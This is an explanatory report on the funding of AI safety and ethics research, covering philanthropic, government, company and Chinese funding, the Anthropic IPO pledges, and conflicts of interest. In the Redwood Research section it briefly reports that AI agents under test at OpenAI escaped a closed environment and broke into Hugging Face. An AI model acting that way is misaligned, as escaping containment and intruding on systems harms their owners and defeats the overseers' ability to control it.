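For a few months in 2022, the field seemed to have a second donor on the scale of Open Philanthropy. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the FTX Future Fund that February. According to McAleese, it had given about $32 million to AI safety by August. Ought, a non-profit building a research assistant called Elicit, got $5 million. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, got $1.5 million for theoretical work on alignment, and ML Safety Scholars, a summer course for students, got $490,000. The fund accepted about 4% of applications.

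FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised. Some grantees lost money they were counting on, and others had to return money they had received. McAleese writes that many grants made after 11 August had to be returned through the bankruptcy process, and he leaves them out of his $32 million total. He warns that this figure may still be too high if the fund never paid some earlier grants in full.

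A university could perhaps absorb such a loss, but it was much worse for an independent researcher who had left a job for a promised grant, or for a small group that had already spent the money.

FTX's collapse also affected other applicants. People in effective altruism had expected the company's founders to give hundreds of millions of dollars a year to various causes, and some had planned new projects accordingly. By mid-2023, AI safety grantmakers, who had complained for years of too few good projects, were reporting more than they could afford to fund. FTX's collapse was one cause, but the release of ChatGPT in the same month had also brought many new people into the field.

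### The foundations behind research on AI ethics

None of the yearly totals above includes research on fairness and accountability. McAleese deliberately leaves out work on fairness, privacy and the labour market, and 80,000 Hours counted only donors who gave in the name of effective altruism. No comparable yearly totals exist for AI ethics, whose funders mostly support it through older programmes on civil rights, journalism, education or democracy.

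The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative began in January 2017 with a commitment of $27 million for AI ethics. That was almost as much as Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, and more than Farquhar's totals for AI safety from 2014 to 2017 combined. AI Impacts mentions the initiative only in passing, as a new centre at the MIT Media Lab with unspecified plans. MIT shared it with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. The Omidyar Network, set up by the founder of eBay, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, each promised $10 million. The Knight Foundation, best known for supporting journalism, promised $5 million.

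This money went to universities with established staff and reputations. Open Philanthropy was also supporting some university research by then, but it had to help create many of the organisations it wanted to fund.

The largest commitment came in October 2025, when ten foundations announced Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to spend $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network lead it, and the Ford Foundation is a member. The members chose five areas in which they want people to have more say over AI: democracy, education, work and the economy, culture, and security. A foundation that starts from such a list looks for groups that know how AI affects teachers, workers or voters. It doesn't need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe or compare a grant on AI with one on malaria.

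If the foundations spend the money evenly, Humanity AI will provide $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. Only part of it will pay for research, because the coalition also supports public education, the arts and advocacy. Both kinds of funder support work on policy and on independent checks of AI systems. But a researcher who studies biased risk scores and one who studies how to control a superhuman system would usually apply to different foundations and have to convince them of different things.

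## What do governments and AI companies pay for?

Governments and AI companies both employ safety researchers and give grants to outside ones. Companies can also give outside researchers access to their models and to the computers that run them. Company grants have been small compared with those of the field's main donors, but the AI boom has made some companies' founders and staff rich enough to give on a similar scale.

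### American and British grants

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's university research, has run a programme for each of the two communities, each with a private partner. The first, on fairness in AI, began in 2019. NSF and Amazon each promised up to $10 million over three years, and NSF alone chose the projects. The second, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, began in 2023 with about $20 million, part of it from Open Philanthropy. It covered systems that rely on machine learning, such as self-driving car software.

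NSF required applicants to address safety directly, for instance by studying what a car does when it meets something its designers did not foresee. It ruled out projects that would improve safety only as a side effect of better ordinary performance, such as helping a car recognise pedestrians more accurately. If those projects counted, almost any AI researcher could claim to work on safety.

The British government's AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models and does its own research. It says it has recruited over 100 technical staff. That is twice the number McAleese counted there in 2025, but some may have left and others may not do safety research as he defined it.

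The AI Security Institute's first grants went to 20 projects on the risks of using AI in large systems such as hospitals, energy grids and financial markets. According to the institute's *Grants*, its Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. A small non-profit, unlike a university, may struggle to pay its staff while it waits for the money.

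The Alignment Project is much larger. The institute launched it on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million (about $20 million) from governments, companies and foundations. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants for technical work on alignment and oversight at only about $12 million. That is far below Berger's figure of roughly $50 million for technical safety research that year, presumably because Transformer counted fewer subjects.

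The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its staff shortlisted 101 of them, a step for which the timetable in the institute's *How to apply* allowed one week. Staff then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before outside experts and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The institute funded 60 projects, about one in 13 of the applications, compared with about one in eight in the Future of Life Institute's competition ten years earlier.

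New partners had added £12 million by the time the institute announced the winners in February 2026. This brought the total to £27 million, enough for an average of about £450,000 per project. The winners came from eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

The institute and the department both promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but it does not seem to have happened. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. It also described the £27 million as already awarded, whereas the department had called it "available" in February. If the first round used all of it, a second would have needed new donors or more public money.

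Public funding for the institute rose by £120 million in October, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, and the extra money can pay for staff and computing as well as grants. By then, private funding had already exceeded the Alignment Project's budget. Coefficient Giving committed $160 million, more than four times that budget, to Resolution, the new organisation of Geoffrey Irving, who was the institute's chief scientist when the project began.

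### What the Alignment Project bought

The project pays for work by people from many disciplines, including some who came to alignment from other careers. The institute describes three of the 60 projects in detail.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning it should judge claims without pursuing aims of its own. The system also tracks where its information came from, which should help it separate facts from opinions. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, an example of how advisers and applicants can overlap in a field of this size.

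The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study rules and incentives for AI systems. Part of their project concerns memory. A person cannot choose to forget a secret learned during a negotiation, but a designer can make an AI system forget it. Designers can therefore influence the system's behaviour in a way that economists have not been able to with people.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Many settings of those numbers can fit the training data, and it is hard to predict which one an optimiser will reach. Silverstein and a colleague designed an optimiser whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If that still holds for large models, researchers might be able to shift the odds towards a model that behaves well. The project will test whether they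 can. For now, the method makes training more predictable but has not been shown to make models safer.

### Safeguarded AI and Canada's institute

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that pays for high-risk research, has a separate £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Its researchers want to provide mathematical guarantees about what an AI system does.

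Suppose an AI system helps run an electricity grid. The researchers would first write a mathematical model of the grid, then state precisely what must never happen, such as a power line overloading. The system would have to supply a proof that its plan obeys the rule, and a simpler program would check the proof before the plan went ahead. People could then rely on the plan without understanding or trusting the system that made it. But the proof concerns the model of the grid, so an error in the model can still cause a blackout. Writing an accurate model is much harder for a hospital or a city than for a grid.

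ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams with expertise in formal verification (proving that a program meets its specification) and category theory (a branch of mathematics that helps researchers combine small models into larger ones). Other teams study how such systems would fit into society.

Canada set up an AI Safety Institute in 2024, with a budget of C$50 million over five years. The research organisation CIFAR runs the institute's research programme, part of which pays for projects that the Alignment Project selected. According to Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, four Canadian researchers received funding this way. This was probably less work for Canada than running its own competition, but it also gave reviewers for a British-led project a say in which Canadian work went ahead.

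### Why Chinese researchers depend on the state and on companies

China has 539 billionaires, and one or two of them could fund a large independent AI safety field there, but none has. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, argues that the shortage of money holds the field back more than any lack of concern about AI. It describes talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on safety full time but could find few jobs outside poorly funded doctoral programmes.

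Chinese law gives the government a large say in what charities do. The Charity Law of 2016 requires them to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and it puts all charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Donors mostly choose causes that the state already approves of. In 2023, health received 37% of donations and education 25%. Chinese charities received about $21 billion that year, compared with $557 billion in the United States.

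Foreign donors cannot easily make up the difference. Under another 2016 law, a foreign non-profit must register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public security authorities oversee the system. Shawn Shieh, a researcher quoted by ChinaTalk, found that many Chinese non-profits used to get 80% to 90% of their money from abroad and now get that share from within China. A foundation such as Coefficient Giving therefore could not create independent Chinese institutes the way it has created American ones.

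AI safety research in China depends on the state and companies for funding. The main institutions with safety programmes, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, have government backing and also build AI models, so their safety teams compete with other projects for money and staff. The Shanghai laboratory comes closest to an exception, as it has a dedicated safety programme and produced about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI. China's counterpart to the British institute, founded in February 2025, has no budget or staff of its own and relies on people employed by other institutions.

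Companies supply 77% of charitable donations in China, while individuals supply most of them in the United States. Some Chinese firms sell AI safety services, so their researchers need to work on problems that customers will pay to solve.

State support can still produce a lot of research. By ETO's figures, China's output of safety articles has grown far faster than America's. ChinaTalk's complaint is about the kind of research. A young American can join a small non-profit and spend years on an idea that no official or company yet thinks important, while a young person in China would usually have to persuade an established institution first.

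### Salaries, grants and computing from AI companies

Companies probably spend far more on their own safety researchers than on grants to outsiders. McAleese lists 85 technical safety staff across Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which is probably an undercount. If each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, to take an illustrative figure, the total would be $85 million. That is over 11 times OpenAI's one-off gift to the Alignment Project, but less than 1% of the $12 billion or more that Anthropic alone spent on its operations in 2025.

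Employees of AI companies can study models before release and use far more computing power than most universities have. But the employer decides how long the work continues. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and disbanded it within a year.

That team also ran one of the first large grant programmes by an AI company. In December 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million, some of it from Eric Schmidt, for research on how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million. One suggested subject was whether a weak model can train a stronger one without passing on its mistakes. Researchers can test this today by having an older model supervise a newer one, as a stand-in for a person supervising a superhuman system.

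Also in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. The fund started with just over $10 million from the companies and a few philanthropists. Much of that money was for better ways to test models for dangerous abilities.

OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (£5.6 million) to the Alignment Project in February 2026, about a fifth of the total and enough to fund 12 projects at the average grant size. In a statement quoted by Business Today, OpenAI said the money would let the institute support more vetted projects without changing how it chose them. The company justified paying outsiders by saying that they can pursue ideas that do not suit any one company's plans, including research that would still matter if today's methods of building AI stopped working. A later section considers whether company money affects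 what people study.

Companies also give credits, which researchers can spend only on the companies' products. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models further. The grants are for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

In computer security, the same skills can help both defenders and attackers. One proposed experiment would train a model to find and repair security weaknesses, then measure how much better it had become at defence and at attack. If defence improved much more, developers might be able to release useful security models without helping criminals as much. The researchers would also have to check that the model's skill at attack was not just hidden, since someone who downloads the model could restore that skill with more training.

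Such experiments need computing more than cash, so credits suit them well. But credits don't cover a researcher's living costs, and they are of little use to a sociologist who wants to interview hospital staff about an AI system.

Credits make company spending hard to compare with other grants, because a company counts them at the price it charges customers and they may cost it much less to provide. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reports the largest offer of this kind: OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised up to £100 million, mostly in computing and model credits, to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI's share is about 18 times its gift to the Alignment Project. Much of the lab's work will use AI to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines, rather than make AI itself safe.

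### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI. After the company reorganised in October 2025, the foundation held about 26% of it, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The foundation promised to spend $25 billion on curing diseases and on "AI resilience", its term for helping society withstand the risks of AI.

In March 2026 the foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year on the life sciences, the economic effects of AI, AI resilience and community programmes. AI resilience includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on children as well as the safety of models, so not all of that money is for safety research. The foundation's first big round of grants, announced in December 2025, gave $40.5 million to 208 American non-profits, mostly for community work.

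### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading in New York on 19 November 2026, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Being a public benefit corporation does not oblige the company to give money away.

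Anthropic nevertheless says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to public purposes. The promises behind that figure differ in how firm they are:

| Source | Size | How firm the promise is |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 846,840,960 shares, worth $70 billion at the listing price of $83 | Anthropic has issued the shares, but to a subsidiary that it owns |
| The seven founders | 80% of their shares, worth about $112 billion at the listing price | The pledges are not legally binding |
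| Staff gifts | About $23 billion, on an outside estimate | The sum depends on staff carrying out their pledges |
| Anthropic's matching of staff gifts | More than 550 million shares, about $53 billion on the same estimate | Anthropic has set the shares aside, but staff must give first |

The shares in Anthropic's new public benefit fund amount to just under 5% of the company, based on the number given in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If the share price rises by half, to $124.50, the board may add another 2% of the company's shares, and it may do so again after each further rise of that size. In *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, Sultan and Shah list possible uses that include donations to non-profits, direct payments to groups of people and help for workers affected by AI. Anthropic has ruled out lobbying and political contributions.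 Safety research could qualify, but the company has not committed any of the fund to it.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the seven founders' holdings, which add up to about 1.7 billion shares. Four-fifths of those would be worth $113 billion at $83 each, close to the $112 billion that the press reported for their pledges. A $10 fall in the share price would cut the value of the pledges by almost $14 billion. The founders can also change their minds, since the pledges are voluntary and revocable (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). They could keep their pledges without losing control of the company. Each can sell or give away up to 98% of the shares they held at the listing and still help to direct the special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters.

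About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the matching programme, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The company adds three shares for each one that an early employee gives to charity, and one for each that a newer employee gives. An early employee who gives shares worth $100,000 therefore directs $400,000 to charity. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* takes its estimates of staff gifts and matching from the news site TechCrunch. The $156 billion also includes the Public Benefit Fund, at a share price of about $95, but excludes the founders' pledges.

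Little of this money can arrive immediately. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, according to an Associated Press report published by KSL. Some will then put shares into donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund gives up the money and usually gets a tax deduction straight away, but can wait years before recommending a charity. Early figures could therefore include billions of dollars in gifts before any researcher has received a grant.

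Nobody knows how much will go to safety research. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that staff favour safety research and organisations linked to effective altruism, but the movement also supports work on global poverty and animal welfare. Charities in both areas are already preparing for donations. At least one founder plans to give to a savings programme for American children.

If just 1% of the estimated $76 billion in staff gifts and matching went to safety research, the field would receive $760 million, compared with a little under $500 million from all its charitable funders in 2025. Donors might spread the money over many years, and a lower share price would reduce it. The field's largest existing funder may also benefit from Anthropic's rise, because Moskovitz was an early investor. A spokesperson said that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they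 would not profit from it personally.

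## Does the source of the money affect what is studied?

A funder can shape research without telling anyone what to conclude. It chooses which projects to pay for, and its grants affect who can afford to stay in the field. Researchers may also be reluctant to offend it, even if it never threatens anyone.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how tobacco companies used funding to try to influence academics. Lawyers for the industry's research council rejected proposals based on the premise that nicotine was addictive, but funded research on whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer. Two companies worked with politicians to cut off federal money to Stanton Glantz, a scientist who opposed them. Another company withheld its usual support for a law conference at the University of Toronto after law students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling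 tobacco to a minor.

Tobacco companies gained from even honest studies of pet birds, because the scientists doing them might otherwise have been studying cigarettes. Historians know the companies intended this because lawsuits brought out their internal documents. Researchers have only a few leaked documents from the funders of AI research, so most studies of those funders' influence count financial ties instead.

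### Company money in university departments

Abdalla and Abdalla looked up 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They used web pages and CVs to find out who had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies. They then widened the search to any financial tie, including a doctoral fellowship, an internship or consulting work. The percentages cover only professors whose funding they could determine, and the three groups overlap:

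| Professors | Company grant or award | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Those with at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

Another 16 professors with ethics papers did not publish enough information to classify, so the true share with a company grant could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. The 97% figure is probably too high, because a single internship listed on a web page counted as a tie, while a professor who listed nothing counted as unknown rather than as having no tie.

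Professors who wrote about ethics had received company grants no more often than AI professors in general. The companies therefore seem to have funded AI research broadly, with no sign that they singled out people who might criticise them.

Abdalla and Abdalla conclude that company money gives companies influence over what ethics researchers work on. They do not claim that the companies intended this, and they warn against generalising from four elite universities. Their count of funded professors cannot establish that influence, because it does not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote, or what the same professor wrote before and after a grant. A company might change a researcher's interests, or it might pick researchers whose interests already suit it.

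Later studies cover far more papers but have the same difficulty. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences and found that company-funded papers increasingly cite one another. This could mean that companies are steering research toward their own interests, or only that their grantees work on similar problems. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in one in three peer-reviewed papers on natural language processing, but takes no position on whether these conflicts do harm.

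Medicine has much better evidence. Reviews of drug trials have repeatedly found that company-funded trials favour the sponsor's product more often than other trials do, even when their methods are sound. Medical researchers have enough trials to compare results by funder, and in some cases by the share of money that came from industry. The studies of AI research make no such comparison, so they show how often funders could influence research without measuring the effect of that influence.

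### An audit that the company paid for

Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, by contrast, examined a single paper closely. Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job applicants, had paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit its product. The software gives applicants tasks and scores them by how closely they resemble an employer's successful staff.

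The auditors tested the software against the four-fifths rule, an American guideline. It says that the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If 50% of men pass, for example, at least 40% of women should pass. The software met the rule. FAccT accepted the paper in 2021.

Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. The company also set the limits of the audit. The published paper disclosed all this and stated that Pymetrics had not altered the methods or results. But FAccT's reviewers may not have known who had paid, because they read papers without the authors' names and the conference did not yet require full funding disclosures at the review stage. Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited".

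Young and colleagues concede that independent auditors might have reached the same result, but they doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. Their better argument is about the choice of question. The company asked whether its software met the four-fifths rule, a narrow legal test that a product can pass while still treating applicants unfairly in other ways. An honest answer was useful to the company because readers could mistake it for a finding that the software was fair overall.

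One paper, chosen because of its conflicts, is not evidence of how common such cases are. Young and colleagues also disclose a conflict of their own, a social relationship with the founder of a competitor to Pymetrics. The arrangement also had a benefit, because the auditors could inspect source code that the company normally keeps secret. ProPublica and the Gender Shades researchers had worked from the outside, but some questions require access that only the company can give.

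The critics' wider complaint was about FAccT itself, whose sponsors in 2021 included Google DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft, OpenAI and several foundations. At least nine members of its steering committee listed technology companies as their employers. FAccT introduced more detailed funding disclosures in 2022.

### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

Timnit Gebru, a co-author of "Gender Shades", co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI until December 2020, when she left after a dispute over another paper. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which she wrote with colleagues inside and outside Google, warned that ever larger language models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudices from their training text and produce fluent writing that people mistake for understanding.

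Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had arrived for internal review a day before its deadline and had left out relevant research, including work on making models more efficient. He said the company had accepted her resignation. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

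Young and colleagues call the episode an attempt to censor research critical of Google's business. Dean's objections were about quality and procedure, and a company may reasonably review what its staff publish. But according to documents leaked to Reuters that month, which Abdalla and Abdalla cite, Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations teams on certain subjects. That makes it hard to believe Google's reviewers cared only about quality.

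Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP, three groups that support under-represented researchers, said in 2021 that they would no longer take Google's money. In December of that year Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute to study AI outside the large companies, with support from the MacArthur and Ford foundations, among others.

The case is good evidence that an employer can obstruct a paper and that a dispute over one can cost a researcher her job. It is weaker evidence about grants, because a company has much less power over a professor it funds than over its own staff. Reluctance to offend is even harder to document, because a paper that someone decided not to write leaves no record. One participant in the FAccT survey by Laufer and colleagues said that "some questions are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research", but this is one person's account.

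### One large donor and its friends

The older worry in AI safety is about a single donor, Coefficient Giving, which openly prefers some subjects to others. Its co-founder Cari Tuna told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that bias and job losses deserve attention, but that the organisation will keep spending most of its AI money on what it considers the biggest risks. Critics also ask whether personal ties to AI companies affect which safety projects it supports.

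The organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, disclosed some of those ties when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. According to the grant page (Open Philanthropy, 2017), he shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. He was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

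The page presents OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best fitted the funder's plans, and says that this judgement rested largely on the views of the funder's technical advisers, whom it does not name. It also gives a reason for the grant unrelated to friendship, namely that OpenAI would probably matter a great deal if advanced AI arrived early, and that a seat on its board would give the funder some say over safety. The ties gave readers a reason to examine the argument more carefully, though they do not prove favouritism.

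In August 2017 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, generally stopped publishing disclosures of relationships between its staff and grantees, and removed most of the old ones from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some of them had intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Under the current *Conflict of Interest Policy*, staff who investigate grants must report relevant relatives, partners, close friends and former employers to the organisation. Its lawyers can then recommend an independent reviewer or take the staff member off the grant. The policy also discourages staff from sitting on grantees' boards. These rules are public, but outsiders usually cannot see how the organisation applied them to a particular grant.

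The ties later extended to Anthropic, which Dario and Daniela Amodei co-founded with others. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela, joined the company in January 2025 to work on its safety policy, according to Fortune (2025). Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic.

Some critics have pointed to specific effects. Shortly after the 2017 grant, Hoffman suspected in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI would divert money from groups such as MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute did not lose funding at first, since Open Philanthropy gave it far more the following year. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. The refusal does not prove that motive, because a funder with no ties to Anthropic might also reject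 a campaign to halt AI development if it expected the campaign to fail.

The evidence is clearer that a dominant donor can shape a field by accident. Open Philanthropy's trouble hiring grantmakers slowed its funding of technical safety research. In a field with many funders, others could have made up for that.

Coefficient Giving's influence has limits. Most researchers who publish safety papers at the main machine learning conferences have no visible tie to the field's organisations or funders, so they probably do not need Coefficient Giving's approval to continue. The small non-profits that test AI systems and advise on policy depend much more on a few donors.

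### Redwood Research and the price of AI shares

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study what had happened. Redwood had received a $36,566,000 grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

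TNW, a technology news site, argues that scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff held about $370 billion for charity. If they gave away 10% of it a year, that would be $37 billion. If share prices halved, the same 10% would be $18.5 billion, and organisations might have to lay off staff they had hired when prices were higher.

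Redwood's grant does not yet fit this description well, because most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. Multi-year grants also give an organisation time to adjust. TNW adds that a crash would cut the money for audits just when they were needed most, but that need is less certain, since a crash might also slow the development of dangerous systems.

The problem is more direct when an auditor's donors would lose money from its findings. If a non-profit that receives half its income from Anthropic employees discovers a serious fault in one of the company's models, publishing the discovery could make its donors poorer. Staff could think of this without any donor complaining, although employees who give to safety groups may well want them to find faults.

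Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. A non-profit can satisfy that rule by owning no shares and still rely on gifts from people who own many. Karnofsky himself has noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for possible reviewers, as reported in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

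AI safety organisations have different rules about accepting money from AI companies and their staff. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and says it is usually stricter in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. In March 2026, Transformer reported that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees.

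Even strict rules about funding would not stop companies from controlling who can study their systems. OpenAI chose which investigators to give access to, and an organisation that hopes to be invited again has a reason to be tactful, whoever pays its staff. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest laws that would make companies open their systems to unaffiliated academics, which would remove some of that pressure.

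### Disclosure, limits and public money

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but researchers do not always disclose their ties to industry. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that a prominent article on AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had company affiliations that it did not disclose. The five included a vice president at Meta and founders of AI companies that new regulation might affect. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) found that authors also differ over whether to declare past funding, special access to data or work with a company. It proposes that journals audit papers they have already published.

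Abdalla and Abdalla want people who study technology's effects on society to be financially independent of the companies that make it, because a reader who knows about a conflict of interest still has to guess how much it mattered. They disclose that one of them had been an intern at Google and received money from an institute that gets about a third of its funds from industry.

A donor can also limit its share of an organisation's budget. Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that it was often hesitant to provide too large a share, but admitted that it was doing so for some groups working on AI risk. A limit protects independence only if other donors exist. A main donor that pays no more than half of a group's budget can only match what others give, so a group that needs $10 million and raises $2 million elsewhere ends up with $4 million. Coefficient Giving now publicly asks other funders to enter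 the field and correct its "blind spots".

Public funders can separate the company that pays from the people who choose which research to fund, as in NSF's fairness programme with Amazon and in the Alignment Project. Governments also have preferences, as China's dependence on state and company funding shows. But a researcher who can apply to a government, a foundation and a company has less reason to please any one of them.

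Berger replied that without philanthropy the work often would not happen. Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", he told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He argued that governments move too slowly and struggle to keep technical staff, and that companies should not regulate themselves. He also denied that his organisation was "the Anthropic Foundation".

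This is a strong defence of having funded Redwood, but it does not settle whether a more varied group of donors would also have created other organisations with different ideas about what to study.

### Reich and Berger on the power of donors

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, debated Berger in July 2026 about whether private donors should have this much influence at all. Their conversation appears in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* (Coefficient Giving helps to fund Asterisk and is the main funder of Transformer. Both publications disclose this.)

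Reich argued that large-scale philanthropy turns private wealth into public influence, so it deserves scrutiny rather than gratitude. As an example, he said Bill Gates watched a documentary about a school curriculum while exercising and decided to try the curriculum in American schools. Reich said he also has ideas about education when he exercises, but not the money to act on them. In his view, donors earn legitimacy by paying for long, risky experiments and then asking voters or legislators to adopt the ones that work.

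Berger replied that large gifts are an extension of small ones, in which people act on their own idea of what is good. He thought Reich's standard left too little room for individual freedom. Donors can also help people whom elections and markets neglect, such as children abroad who need a malaria vaccine but have no vote in the United States. Reich answered that people may express their values, but that this does not explain why the public should subsidise them through tax relief.

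Berger's argument gives a good reason for a donor to start research that voters do not yet care about, such as AI safety in 2016. Reich's argument is more persuasive once that research begins to affect the law or becomes the main check on powerful companies, because the results then affect people who never chose the donor. However, Reich warned against demanding measurable results within a year, since that would discourage the risky work that philanthropy is best placed to support.

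Despite his criticism, Reich advised busy new donors to consider giving through organisations such as Coefficient Giving, which already have expert staff. That would probably get money to researchers faster, but it would concentrate more decisions in one place. Berger expected well under half of the new money to be given on Coefficient Giving's advice. About half of the new money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, most of that foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI.

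## How did universities begin to train researchers in AI safety and ethics?

In 2012, a doctoral student who wanted to work on the control of advanced AI had almost no access to supervisors who knew the subject, funding for several years, relevant courses, places to publish or jobs afterwards. Most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently, according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Few professors would have supervised a thesis on the subject, and the few jobs were at small institutes such as MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

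A student interested in biased software was only slightly better off. Sweeney and Dwork could publish in established computer science venues, but people with similar questions hardly knew of one another before the 2014 Montreal workshop.

Jobs and places to publish came fairly quickly. DeepMind and OpenAI were hiring safety researchers by 2016, and the FAT* and AIES conferences first met in 2018. Supervisors took longer to find, because universities mostly appoint professors who already have doctorates and a record of research in the subject.

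### Berkeley and the groups that followed

Berkeley had the best-known early group of doctoral students in AI safety, at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded in 2016. Students at Berkeley soon had several possible supervisors. Russell and Anca Dragan jointly advised Cassidy Laidlaw, who studied how to align AI systems with human values. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Dawn Song jointly advised Dan Hendrycks.

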